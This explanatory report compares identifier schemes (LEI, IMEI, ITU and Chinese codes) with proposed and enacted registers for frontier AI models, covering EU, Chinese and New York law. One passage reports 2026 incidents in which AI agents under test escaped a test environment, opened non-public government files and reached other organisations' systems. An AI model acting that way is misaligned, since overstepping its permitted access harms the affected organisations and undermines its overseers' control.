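A missing LEI matters most when a company wants to trade or borrow. Since January 2018, European Union rules, which brokers summed up as "no LEI, no trade", have barred investment firms from trading for a client that is eligible for an LEI but doesn't have one.

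### What drives adoption and accuracy

The number of LEIs rose from around half a million to nearly a million during 2017, before the European rule applied, as companies realised that they would soon be unable to buy or sell securities without one. Many did not get one in time, so the European markets regulator allowed six months in which a firm could still trade for a client without an LEI, provided that it first collected the documents to apply on the client's behalf.

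India shows a similar effect more recently. GLEIF (2024) links a rise in India's quarterly growth rate, from 9% to 12.1%, to a new requirement there, when the worldwide rate was 2.8%. For 2025, Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, reported growth of 49.2% in India and 13.5% worldwide, with more than 355,000 new LEIs. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) for the second quarter counts over 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026 and attributes the fast growth in India, Latvia and Lithuania mainly to regulation. Although GLEIF has an interest in promoting the LEI, it has little reason to exaggerate the role of regulation. Even 3.1 million is a small fraction of the world's companies, so most companies that face no requirement apparently do without an LEI.

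A rule that makes companies apply for an LEI won't necessarily make them renew it. An "active" LEI in these statistics belongs to an entity that is still operating, even if its record has lapsed. LEI Worldwide calculated from GLEIF's figures for April 2026 that 38% of active LEIs, more than a million records, had lapsed. The rate was 60% in the United States, 55% in the United Kingdom, 44% in France, 22% in Germany and 15% in India. LEI Worldwide sells renewals and benefits if companies worry about lapses, but GLEIF's own report, *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026), also gives an overall renewal rate of only 57.1%. The renewal rate was 61.9% in the third quarter of 2022, when there were 2.12 million active LEIs, as another vendor relays in *Higher data quality due to increasing renewal rate in the third quarter*. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but these figures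 give no sign that renewal has improved as the system has grown by nearly half.

LEI Worldwide, a vendor, attributes India's low lapse rate to its central bank tying LEIs to ongoing banking obligations. A company with a loan has a reason to keep its LEI valid until the loan ends, whereas a company that needed one for a single trade may never have to show it again. LEI Worldwide also observes that the American and British markets have the most LEI providers, and suspects that these providers compete to issue LEIs rather than to keep them current. Both explanations could be true, and some of the lapsed records may belong to funds that opened for one deal. It is probably easier for a regulator to tell banks to ask for a current LEI every year than to make issuers chase customers who no longer need one.

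GLEIF's average data quality score was 99.99 in February 2026, when well over a million records were presumably out of date or at least unconfirmed, so the score can't depend much on whether a company has recently confirmed its details. A better reason to trust the records is that they are public and anyone who spots a mistake can challenge it. The average challenge that month took four days to close. This process only corrects errors that somebody notices, such as when a bank finds that a client has moved.

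The owner of a phone with a duplicated IMEI usually has no reason to complain, because the phone works. Duplicates harm theft victims, tax offices and the police, but they don't supply the number, so operators and regulators have to look for duplicates themselves. An ITU work item describes methods that analyse network data after the fact, for instance to find one number in use on several devices. Even then, the data may not show which phone had the number first, and blocking the number would also cut off its rightful owner.

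Colombia had some success in controlling duplicate device identifiers. A 2016 analysis found that almost 13% of devices had been used with several SIM cards within 30 days. This suggested duplication, though people who often swap cards would produce the same pattern. The country began to control duplicates in 2017, and ITU reports a sharp fall afterwards. The timing is consistent with the controls having worked, though nobody seems to have separated their effect from other causes.

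Bangladesh started much later. Its National Equipment Identity Register went live on 1 January 2026 and is eventually supposed to admit only approved phones to the networks. Two days later, the government announced that about 39.1 million phones had used the same IMEI, a row of 14 nines, over the previous decade, as bdnews24.com reported in *Millions of ‘cloned handsets’ to remain active in Bangladesh despite NEIR rollout* (2026). But according to Dhaka Tribune, the figure counts combinations of identity document, telephone number and IMEI rather than phones, so a single phone that had three SIM cards could appear three times. There were still far too many phones to cut off, so the government tagged them as "grey" and promised that no phone already in use would lose its connection. Phone traders had blocked roads in protest before the launch, and some of them vandalised the regulator's office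 on launch day.

The new register also contained errors. One man found 212 handsets under his national identity number, according to The Daily Star's *NEIR rollout triggers network issues, NID mismatches*, and an official blamed such cases on old data that operators had uploaded as if it were current. Banglalink, an operator that had recommended a phased launch, reported unexpected disconnections and attributed them to the platform's capacity and synchronisation. If the country had checked IMEIs from the start, it would have had to refuse only a few phones at a time, mostly new ones in shops. By 2026, it could not enforce the rule without disconnecting millions of people.

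The schemes also differ in what a number can be checked against. An LEI issuer can consult a business register that exists for other reasons. A browser can test a signature with the method that the OID names and find out at once whether it works. A phone network has only the IMEI that the phone sends and the rule that the same number shouldn't be in two places at once. A register of AI models would start with no independent public record of who has trained what, and chips can carry out a training run that has no number. If the register began soon, it might have one advantage over phone networks, a small backlog, because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

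## The case for an identifier scheme set up through a standards body

Only a handful of companies would have to join a register of frontier models at first, but someone would still have to define what gets a number and maintain the list. The case for giving this job to ISO, IEC or ITU is fairly modest. They have long experience of keeping names unique among organisations that have little reason to trust one another, and no single government would own the register. They wouldn't have to judge whether a model is safe.

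### One name for many records

If ten regulators and testing institutes each number models in their own way, translating between every pair of them takes 45 matching tables. If each body also records a shared identifier beside its own number, ten lists are enough, and an eleventh body adds one list rather than ten tables. Nobody has to give up their own numbering or open their files to the others. The regulator, the institute and the hospital could link their three reports on Model 4 in the same way.

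Ideally, a model would get its identifier before release. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes three cases from 2026. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Anthropic systems under evaluation reached other organisations' systems after a configuration error. All three incidents happened during testing, when a model may have only an internal code name. If the developer later sells the model, perhaps after more training, a buyer can't tell from the product name whether it is the model in the incident report.

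The identifier also has to outlast the product, because developers rename and withdraw models, and companies merge or go bankrupt. Under A.19, ITU's draft rules, a register lists the first applicant and the current owner, with the date of the last transfer if the scheme allows transfers. If the governing text also forbids reusing identifiers, the identifier in a 2027 incident report will still lead to the right entry in 2040, even if the weights have changed owners. A retired model would keep its number and entry. The draft has no field for "withdrawn", but a committee could add one.

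A developer whose application the authority rejects can appeal, and the ITU study group takes part in the appeal. This gives a company some protection when the authority is based in a rival's country. However, the draft provides for appeals only in disputes between the authority and applicants. A hospital that believes an entry is wrong is not an applicant, so it can only complain.

Application fees would fund the registration authority. If it cost $1 million a year to run and received 200 applications, it would have to charge $5,000 for each. That fee would be negligible for a company spending many millions on a training run but significant for a student adapting an open model at home, so a cost-recovery scheme works best if the register covers only a narrow class of objects. The register would not need public funding, so no parliament could close it by cutting its budget. However, the authority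 would get its income from the same companies whose inadequate applications it is supposed to refuse.

### How well standards bodies suit the job

The best evidence on whether to use a standards body comes from *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. The interviewees thought that ISO, IEC and ITU had strong reputations, robust procedures, broad international representation and a record of standards that made a difference. They also saw problems with adoption, participation, questions of value, and the speed and complexity of the technology. Some of the interviewees write standards for a living, and one of the others said that certain standards-makers see ISO as the solution to every problem.

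The interviews concerned fairness standards for language models, and people disagree about what those standards should achieve. Assigning identification numbers avoids most of that disagreement. A company can apply for a number without conceding that its model is dangerous, and two governments with opposite views of AI can both use it.

Adoption is a bigger problem. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards that let products work together, which companies adopt without much persuasion, from standards that limit harm to others, which usually need a push from regulators or customers. A model identifier looks like the first kind, but it would probably need a push too, because most of the benefit goes to regulators, testers and hospitals rather than to the developer that pays the fee. Roberts and Ziosi also point out that AI models, unlike railway tracks, seldom have to fit together across companies.

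An international standard has one advantage over a national one. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist. A government that wanted to require model identifiers would therefore have a reason to adopt the ISO or ITU scheme instead of inventing its own. The agreement has broad exceptions, as Roberts and Ziosi note, and countries use them.

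Using a standards body is harder to defend on speed. In September 2025, Study Group 2, ITU-T's committee on numbering, had to postpone approving a revision of its telephone numbering plan because, according to ITU, its experts considered comments from Malta, Russia, Sweden and the United Kingdom too fundamental. A text that defines "frontier model" will presumably take longer to approve than one about telephone numbers.

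### What ITU-T has begun

ITU-T is doing a lot of work on identifying AI, nearly all of it on agents. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal on a user's behalf, often by calling other programs or agents, and typically relies on a large language model to decide what to do. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists 25 projects on agents in Study Group 17, the security committee, which started 17 of them at a single meeting in June 2026. Several deal with how to verify an agent's identity and whose instructions it follows.

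One of the new projects, X.aiidm, comes close to needing a model identifier. It is meant to define the data that make up an agent's identity, including how the identity connects to the agent's controller and to the model it runs on. That record has to refer to the model somehow, and without a shared identifier it could give only a trade name or the developer's own label, which would have the same problem as "Model 4". ITU's *Canonical agentic AI identity data model* (2026) lists Canada as the only supporting member so far.

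ITU also launched a focus group on identity for humans and agents in July 2026. A focus group does preparatory work for standards but does not issue them, and this one will hold its first meeting in Paris on 30 November and 1 December 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The group could help work out how an agent shows its credentials to a bank, but the terms of reference published by ITU exclude AI governance, so a register for overseeing frontier models seems to fall outside its remit. The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) reports that no company had committed to anything at the launch.

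The only ITU-T project here that explicitly covers identifying models is for the internet of things (connected devices such as cameras and sensors). ITU's *Metadata for AI model deployment in heterogeneous IoT environments* (2026) describes information to accompany a model, including its identification, its origin and the hardware it needs, so that software can check whether the model will run on a given device. Frontier models are far too big for most such devices, but a committee could perhaps borrow the format for them.

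Other study groups work on models but not on identifiers for them. ITU's *Representation and compression methods of artificial intelligence models* (2025) is an approved Recommendation on storing and shrinking models, and ITU's *Orchestration for AI model training and inference in IMT-2020 networks and beyond* covers managing training inside telephone companies' networks. The project closest to identifying training runs is M.cpii, which Study Group 2 discussed in September 2025. Its title, as given in an ITU document list, refers to identifying computing power so that networks can share it. It would presumably identify the machines available for a computation rather than the computation itself.

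### China's codes for providers, agents and robots

China has gone further than ITU by issuing codes, or rules for codes, for three kinds of object, the first of which is companies. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) covers both labels that people can see and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025) reports that, to support this standard, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards adopted rules for coding the companies that generate or distribute such content. A provider code in a video's metadata can lead an investigator to the company that made the video, but if the company runs five models, the code alone won't show which one it used.

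China's standard for agents, GB/Z 185-2026, looks more like the registers that ISO and ITU describe. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that a registration service provider verifies an agent, then opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues the credentials it uses to identify itself to other agents. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. The codes are hierarchical, so several providers can presumably assign them without creating duplicates. However, the codes identify agents rather than models. A thousand agents with different codes may all run on the same weights, and a fault in those weights would affect all of them.

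For now the agent codes are voluntary guidance. Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom were among the organisations that joined the first pilots in December 2025 (Ma, 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*). SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the government plans to make the identity code mandatory once the pilots have produced enough evidence. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, warns that every agent operating in China may soon need one, and expects China to propose its agent protocols to ISO, IEC and ITU. If the history of company identifiers is any guide, the legal requirement will increase adoption more than the code's design will.

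China also has a national system that gives each humanoid robot a 29-digit identity code, its state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in May. A platform that opened in Beijing in June is meant to track each robot from development to recycling, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Robots are the easiest of the three to count because they can't be duplicated by copying a file.

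| Scheme or project | What it identifies | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.aiidm, ITU-T Study Group 17 | AI agents, with a link to the model | Under study, due June 2027 | ITU |
| Y.IoT-AMDM, ITU-T Study Group 20 | Models for connected devices | Under study, due late 2028 | ITU |
| M.cpii, ITU-T Study Group 2 | Computing power (from the title) | Proposed as of September 2025 | ITU |
| Chinese provider codes | Companies that generate or distribute AI content | Adopted March 2025 | Digital Policy Alert |
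| GB/Z 185, China | Individual AI agents | Guidance issued June 2026 | SESEC |
| Chinese robot codes | Individual humanoid robots | Announced May 2026 | CGTN |

None of these schemes numbers frontier models or training runs.

### An illustration: registering a model and a training run

To see what such a scheme would involve, imagine that an ITU-T study group decided to write one under A.19. The company, thresholds and entries below are fictitious. The study group would first have to define its two classes of object, perhaps like this:

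- A frontier model is one fixed set of weights, with the network design needed to run them, whose training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total.
- A training run is a computation that starts from one set of weights, changes them, and is planned to use at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

The threshold for runs is lower so that the register also covers large later stages of training, which can change a model considerably with a fraction of the original compute. The study group would then work through the items ITU-T requires in the governing text.

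| Item in A.19 | Frontier model | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and reuse | FM, six digits, two check digits; never reused | TR, six digits, two check digits; never reused |
| Who may apply | The organisation that controls the weights | The organisation that directs the run, even if it rents the chips |
| Information on the application | Applicant's details, technical definition, trade names, runs that produced the model | Applicant's details, technical definition, planned dates and compute |
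| Confidential parts | Number of weights, compute, file fingerprint | Compute, and dates until the run ends |
| Review and validation | Within 15 working days; the authority compares the figures with the definition | Within 5 working days; the authority compares the plan with the definition |
| Test for duplicates | Compare file fingerprints | Compare applicants, starting weights and dates |
| Refusal and appeal | A.19's five grounds; informal settlement, then a formal appeal | The same |
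| Maintenance | The owner confirms the details every year | The applicant updates the entry when the run ends |
| Publication | Identifier, trade names, owner, runs, status | Identifier, applicant, status |

The file fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the weights file and that changes if the file does. Under these rules, the register might contain these two entries. The first eight rows are fields that A.19 prescribes, with the contact details shortened here, and the last three are additions of the kind it allows.

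| Field | Specimen model | Specimen training run |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | FM00041231 | TR00031119 |
| First applicant | Example AI Ltd, Dublin | Example AI Ltd, Dublin |
| Date of assignment | 15 November 2027 | 3 May 2027 |
| Date of last transfer | 14 February 2029 | None |
| Current owner | Second Example SA, Paris | Example AI Ltd, Dublin |
| Contact person | B. Example, head of compliance | A. Example, head of compliance |
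| Date of last update | 14 February 2029 | 20 October 2027 |
| Technical definition | 10¹² weights; 1.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total; fingerprint 9c41…e7 | Random starting weights; 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens; 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Trade name | Model 4 | None |
| Related entries | Runs TR00031119 and TR00034708 | Run TR00034708 continued from its weights |
| Status | In use | Completed 20 September 2027 |

The second run added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model's total is higher than the first run's. The check digits follow the same method as those of company identifiers.

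If the hospital's log had recorded FM00041231, anyone could check whether the institute tested the same weights. If the institute's report gave a different model number but listed the same first run, readers would know the two models had a common origin and could ask what the developer changed in between. They would also know whom to ask, since the entry shows that Example AI trained the model and that another company now owns it.

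Most of the form is easy to fill in. Any organisation has a name and an address, and the study group can settle the syntax quickly. With a million numbers available under each prefix, there would be no reason to reuse any. Transfers make sense for a model because its owner can sell the weights. A run is an event, so its entry should keep listing whoever directed it, even after that company sells everything the run produced.

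The technical definition is much harder. Any fixed threshold will eventually cover models that are no longer remarkable. The American reporting threshold lasted fifteen months, less than half the time ISO allows for a project. Read literally, the specimen definition also covers every checkpoint the developer saves after passing the threshold, which could mean hundreds of entries from one run.

Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies deal with well-established questions and partner with newer, quicker institutions on technical details that are still changing. This division of labour might help here. The governing text could fix the syntax, the ownership rules and the ban on reuse, while a group of testing institutes kept the threshold up to date. It isn't clear that A.19 would allow this, because it requires the governing text itself to define the class.

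The people drafting the definition would also need to agree on their vocabulary. ITU's *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* acknowledges that several ITU-T projects already use inconsistent terms for agents.

The test for duplicates catches little besides exact copies. If someone stores the same weights in a less precise number format, the fingerprint changes completely, though the model behaves almost as before. A training run has no file to compare. If Example AI and the cloud company that rents it chips both applied to register the same run, one giving the project's code name and the other a contract number, the authority would have to notice that the dates and amounts of compute were suspiciously similar to detect the duplicate.

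Validation is the weakest item. The authority can check the applicant's arithmetic, but it must rely on the applicant for the number of tokens. If Example AI claimed 12 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, the first run would come to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model to 9.2 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. The model would not need an entry, and no one could tell from its files that the figure was false.

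A.19 suggests that the authority could consult the study group when it validates a definition. This might work well for fonts, but for frontier models it could mean showing a developer's confidential figures to a committee that includes its competitors. An independent evaluator with access to the training logs would be a better choice, but under cost recovery the applicants would have to pay for the evaluator.

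### Numbering under a scheme that already exists

A.19 tells study groups to use existing registers instead of creating new ones where they can, which is an objection to setting up a new identifier scheme. Developers already have several ways to give their models unique names.

A company could number its models and training runs under its own node in the tree of object identifiers. It could also put its company identifier in front of its own serial number, so that each model's name would begin with a code for a company whose existence an issuer has checked. Or it could use the digital object identifier (DOI), which ISO 26324 defines and publishers use for scientific papers. Hugging Face has let users attach DOIs to models since 2022.

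All three provide unique names at little cost, but developers could still disagree about what they are naming. One company might number each checkpoint and another only each product, and neither would have to record how much compute it used or which run a model came from. A standards body could fix this without appointing an authority, by publishing a short standard that defines "model" and "training run", lists the facts to record about each, and specifies which existing identifiers to use. This would follow A.19's advice, and the committee would not have to find an organisation willing to run a register at cost.

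Under such a standard, each developer would keep the entries for its own models. That is probably good enough for matching an incident report to a test result while the developer is in business and has nothing to hide. A separate authority becomes worth its fees when a developer goes bankrupt and its records are lost, or when a developer changes an entry after an accident.

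## The case for registers run by governments

A government can require developers to register their models and fine a company that files a false entry, while a standards body can only offer identifiers to developers who choose to apply. The best-known proposals for registering frontier models are therefore for national registers. Their main purpose is to let officials find out what developers are building, and giving each model a unique name is secondary.

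### Why registration would come first

In the summer of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, governments knew only what developers had chosen to tell them about the newest models, and each developer could only guess what its rivals were doing. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that officials therefore couldn't judge whether the warnings about AI were justified, or who would be responsible if something went wrong. Some people feared catastrophe and others thought the fears were hype, but both sides lacked facts, so collecting them was the sensible first step.

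They also argued on democratic grounds that company executives who answer to shareholders shouldn't be the only people with enough information to decide how fast a powerful technology spreads and which tests it should pass first, because those decisions affect everyone.

Under the proposal, anyone who developed a model somewhat more capable than GPT-4 would have to register it with a national office. The developer would confidentially disclose the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the weights or data files. In the United States, the office could belong to the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and might be able to start work under existing laws, such as export controls. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive information would at least lose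 its registration.

A developer would not have to meet any safety standard to register. Company registration is similar. A company gives its name, address and the name of someone who can receive legal papers, and the registrar doesn't assess the merits of the business. Lawmakers could later require licences, as they do for hospitals and insurers, if the registered information showed a need for them.

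Hadfield and colleagues also expected the register to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, because most of those who complied would mean no harm and those who evaded the rule would deserve a closer look. This part of the argument is weaker, because officials can learn something from a missing entry only if they already know of the developer.

### Visible to officials, visible to courts

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, places the proposal in the longer history of state record-keeping. She uses James Scott's term "legibility" for what a state must be able to see in order to govern. To tax land, rulers needed maps that showed who held each plot, and surnames that stayed the same across records. Modern governments keep similar records of cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities.

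Until about 2022, in her account, AI was fairly easy for governments to see because it was part of things they already regulated, such as a bank's credit decisions or a device for spotting tumours. But large language models have no single use, and even their developers can't predict everything they will do. The most advanced ones are also trade secrets, so a safety agency can't buy one and take it apart the way it can buy a car and crash it.

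Hadfield would set the threshold just above the largest existing model because the government doesn't know about models beyond that size, and she doesn't claim that they are where the danger begins. A threshold set for this reason doesn't have to measure risk well, but someone has to keep moving it as the technology advances.

Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, which would turn the register into what she calls an "off-switch". If a developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its rivals hadn't yet tested for, the government could suspend registrations, and customers would have to stop using the affected models. Software might check a model's registration status every time a customer's program called the model.

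The power to suspend a registration is hard to reconcile with the claim that registration sets no standards. If a company can sell a model only while it is registered, and an official can suspend the registration because of a risk, then registration amounts to a licence that every applicant receives and may later lose. Such a licence might be worth having, but the official would need grounds for the suspension and the developer would want to appeal. They would soon be arguing about how much risk is too much, a question that registration was supposed to postpone until the government knew more. A register without the power to suspend would avoid that argument, but the government would have no quick way to act on the information it collected.

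Hadfield proposes a second register, for AI agents, mainly to help courts. If an agent orders goods for a business and nobody pays, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. When the customer is a company, the supplier can look up who is authorised to receive court papers, without tracing the shareholders. A public register could do the same for agents by linking each one to a person or company that is liable for it. If legislators ever gave agents legal personhood, the register would record the agents themselves and their assets. Private registers could handle disputes among their own members, but not claims by outsiders.

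Officials would read the confidential register of models, while anyone with a claim could consult the public register of agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also supports registering agents, by extending existing digital identity laws. It argues that the companies that build agents should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs those agents.

### A detailed design

Hadfield had already helped to work out the details of a model register. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, suggested four criteria, any one of which would oblige a developer to register a model:

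- it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train;
- its training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens;
- it has at least 10¹² active parameters;
- it took at least 10²³ FLOP, and either its training data came mainly from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or it has been shown to make dangerous work in such a field easier.

A model's parameters are its weights, and its active parameters are the weights it uses for a given token. Many large models use only a small share of their weights at a time. The numbers were examples, chosen to exclude every model released before 2024.

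The criteria overlap, but a model can meet any one of them without meeting the others. Training a model with 10¹¹ weights on 1.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens would take about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too little for the first criterion, but the model would qualify under the second.

The developer would give its legal name, address and contacts, a trade name for the family of models, and a unique name for each version. It would state whether each version was on the market or recalled, and whether the public could download the weights, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have copies. The technical fields would cover:

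- total and active parameters;
- compute, including all later training;
- the amount and types of training data;
- the general architecture and hardware;
- security measures and test results;
- the model's uses, and how the developer monitors it after release.

McKernon and colleagues left out the sources of the training data, at least at first, because they expected developers to resist disclosing them. Hadfield would include them.

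Developers would have to report parameters and compute to within 10%, and the amount of data to within 5%. These margins are sensible for an engineering estimate but work badly with a fixed threshold. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could report 9.9 × 10²⁵, within the margin, and conclude that the first criterion didn't apply.

#### When to register

American drug companies must register a new drug before clinical trials begin, and pesticide makers must register before they start manufacturing. Early registration of AI models would give officials more time to prepare. But the developer wouldn't yet know what the model could do, and many models never reach the public. McKernon and colleagues therefore proposed registration just before public deployment. They accepted that a model can cause harm before then, and thought governments should eventually watch development as well.

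The three incidents of 2026 described earlier have made the drawback of this choice clearer. All three happened during testing, and a register that developers join only at deployment might have had no entry for the models involved. Such a register would also fall short of the 2023 request by Hadfield and colleagues to know who was training the most powerful models.

#### Families and updates

OpenAI's GPT-3 was a set of eight models when the company published it, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and later grew to at least fifty. A full entry for each would have made the register unmanageable. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers group similar models into families, much as the American drug regulator lets manufacturers register medicines together if they differ only in dose. Developers would file complete information only for the most capable version on each measure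 and give just the names of the others.

A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the best existing version by 20% in size, compute or data, or if it did markedly better on a test of dangerous capabilities. A model that came out more than two years after the family was first registered would start a new family. Every member of a family would have to meet the strictest requirements that applied to any member, to discourage developers from putting all their models into one family.

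The update in the specimen register above raised Model 4's compute by 19.6%, from 1.02 × 10²⁶ to 1.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On compute alone, the new version would have needed only a new name. If officials compared each version with the one before, four updates of 19% each would double the compute without requiring a full entry. The register would be more useful for tracking how far the frontier had moved than for finding out what had changed between two similar versions, though each version would at least have a name.

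McKernon and colleagues proposed that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. In September 2024, the US Department of Commerce had proposed quarterly reports on large training projects, covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reporting would burden developers constantly and add little information, while yearly updates would be out of date before the next ones arrived.

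They also wanted fines based on annual turnover, because a fixed sum large enough to worry a leading developer could ruin a small academic team. Fines were the second means of enforcement, after a rule that business customers must use only registered models.

#### Who should operate it

McKernon and colleagues wanted a government agency to do nearly all the work, although private operators often have more technical expertise than a government department and can start sooner. They cited American regulators' reliance on credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft, which investigators criticised after a series of failures.

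These examples are weak evidence against a registration authority of the kind that ISO or ITU would appoint. The rating agencies had to judge whether the companies that paid them were sound, and Boeing had to judge whether its own products were. A registration authority is also funded by applicants' fees, but it mostly checks whether they have filled in the form properly.

A better argument is that officials who read developers' filings every week would come to understand the technology and could advise colleagues who write the rules. If a contractor or an office in Geneva read the filings instead, the government would miss most of this training. The argument assumes that governments can hire people able to understand the filings, and Hadfield acknowledges that most of the relevant knowledge is inside private companies. She also proposes a market of private regulators that the government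 would license and oversee. These regulators would turn the government's safety goals into technical requirements.

McKernon and colleagues recommended that national governments run the register they proposed, because they thought a city or state would struggle to enforce it. In the United States, however, a state has taken the lead.

### What the law requires in late 2026

#### The European Union

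The EU's AI Act provides for two lists. One is a database of high-risk AI systems, which are products built on one or more models, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers will have to register themselves and each system before putting it on the market if its use appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses in fields such as employment, education and policing. Public authorities will also have to register their use of such systems.

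The database holds somewhat more than contact details, although McKernon and colleagues describe it as primarily a contact directory. Providers must also state the system's purpose and status and summarise its data and operating logic. They must give a trade name and "any additional unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable, but they choose the reference themselves, and the database has no field specifically for the underlying model. The Act does require an EU-wide identification number for tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions. Such a test, like a training run, is an event, so the EU has at least accepted the idea of numbering events.

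The other list is for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models that can do many different tasks and might cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models itself. It must publish the list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act doesn't prescribe an identifier for the models.

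Developers normally plan their compute in advance, and a cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours. The Commission should therefore hear of a frontier model well before its training ends. It learns something about the training run from the notification, although the public list contains models rather than runs.

#### China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required companies to file certain algorithms since 2022. The requirement covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much compute they use. Within ten working days of launch, a company must file details including its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment. The regulator publishes part of the filing and assigns it a number, which the company must display on its website or app.

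A second filing applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public. The regulator had accepted 346 of these services by the end of March 2025. Its lists give the model's name, the company and the date. Filing numbers typically combine the place, a romanised model name and a date, as in the fictitious Beijing-MoXing4-20270115. An app that gets its answers from a filed model through the developer's interface can use a simpler local registration, but it has to show users which model it relies on and the model's filing number. Users of such an app can therefore identify the underlying model, which the hospital with Model 4 could not do.

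The generative AI filing comes with a security assessment. Hadfield mentions a draft Chinese standard from 2024 that would require a model to "correctly" answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank. A filed service has a name, an entry, permission to operate and an official finding that its answers are acceptable.

#### New York

In a paper published in February 2026, Hadfield wrote that the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI. But the following month, New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

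Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a "large frontier developer" may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

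The statement lists the company's trading names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change or it transfers ownership of the model. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but the law doesn't provide for a list of their models.

The governor announced in September that registration would begin in November (Infobae, *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas*, 2026). The portal has since opened, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The developers will share the cost of running the office, so this government register also depends on money from the companies in it.

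The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement, which comes to $365,000 over a year, or about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. If a large developer breaks other parts of the Act, for instance by failing to report an incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November. A state spokesperson wouldn't tell The Paypers how the state would enforce registration.

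Under the revenue test, a company that raised billions from investors but sold very little last year could train the largest model in the world without registering. It would still have to publish a report on the model at release, because that duty applies to frontier developers of any size.

The developer publishes this report on its own website, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't list the model's name, version or compute among the required contents, though the drafters presumably took the name for granted. The official form for reporting critical safety incidents must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use, but doesn't have to cover which model was involved.

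The Act also requires large developers to send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. This duty is the Act's closest equivalent to Hadfield's confidential disclosure, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may learn about unreleased models this way, although the law doesn't say how the summaries should identify them.

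#### Other American measures

According to Mondaq, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But California has no register of developers. Companies publish the documents on their own websites and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to California's law but with independent audits, and mentions no register.

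The federal order of 2023, which covered even planned training, came closest to a register of training runs. Its general threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10²³. As of September 2024, McKernon and colleagues knew of no model above the general threshold. The Department of Commerce never finalised its quarterly reporting requirement, and no federal registration duty has replaced the order since its repeal. According to Mondaq, the Trump administration has been promoting a comprehensive federal law instead of separate state ones. Such a law could override New York's register.

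| Measure | What it covers | Threshold | When | Identifier | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
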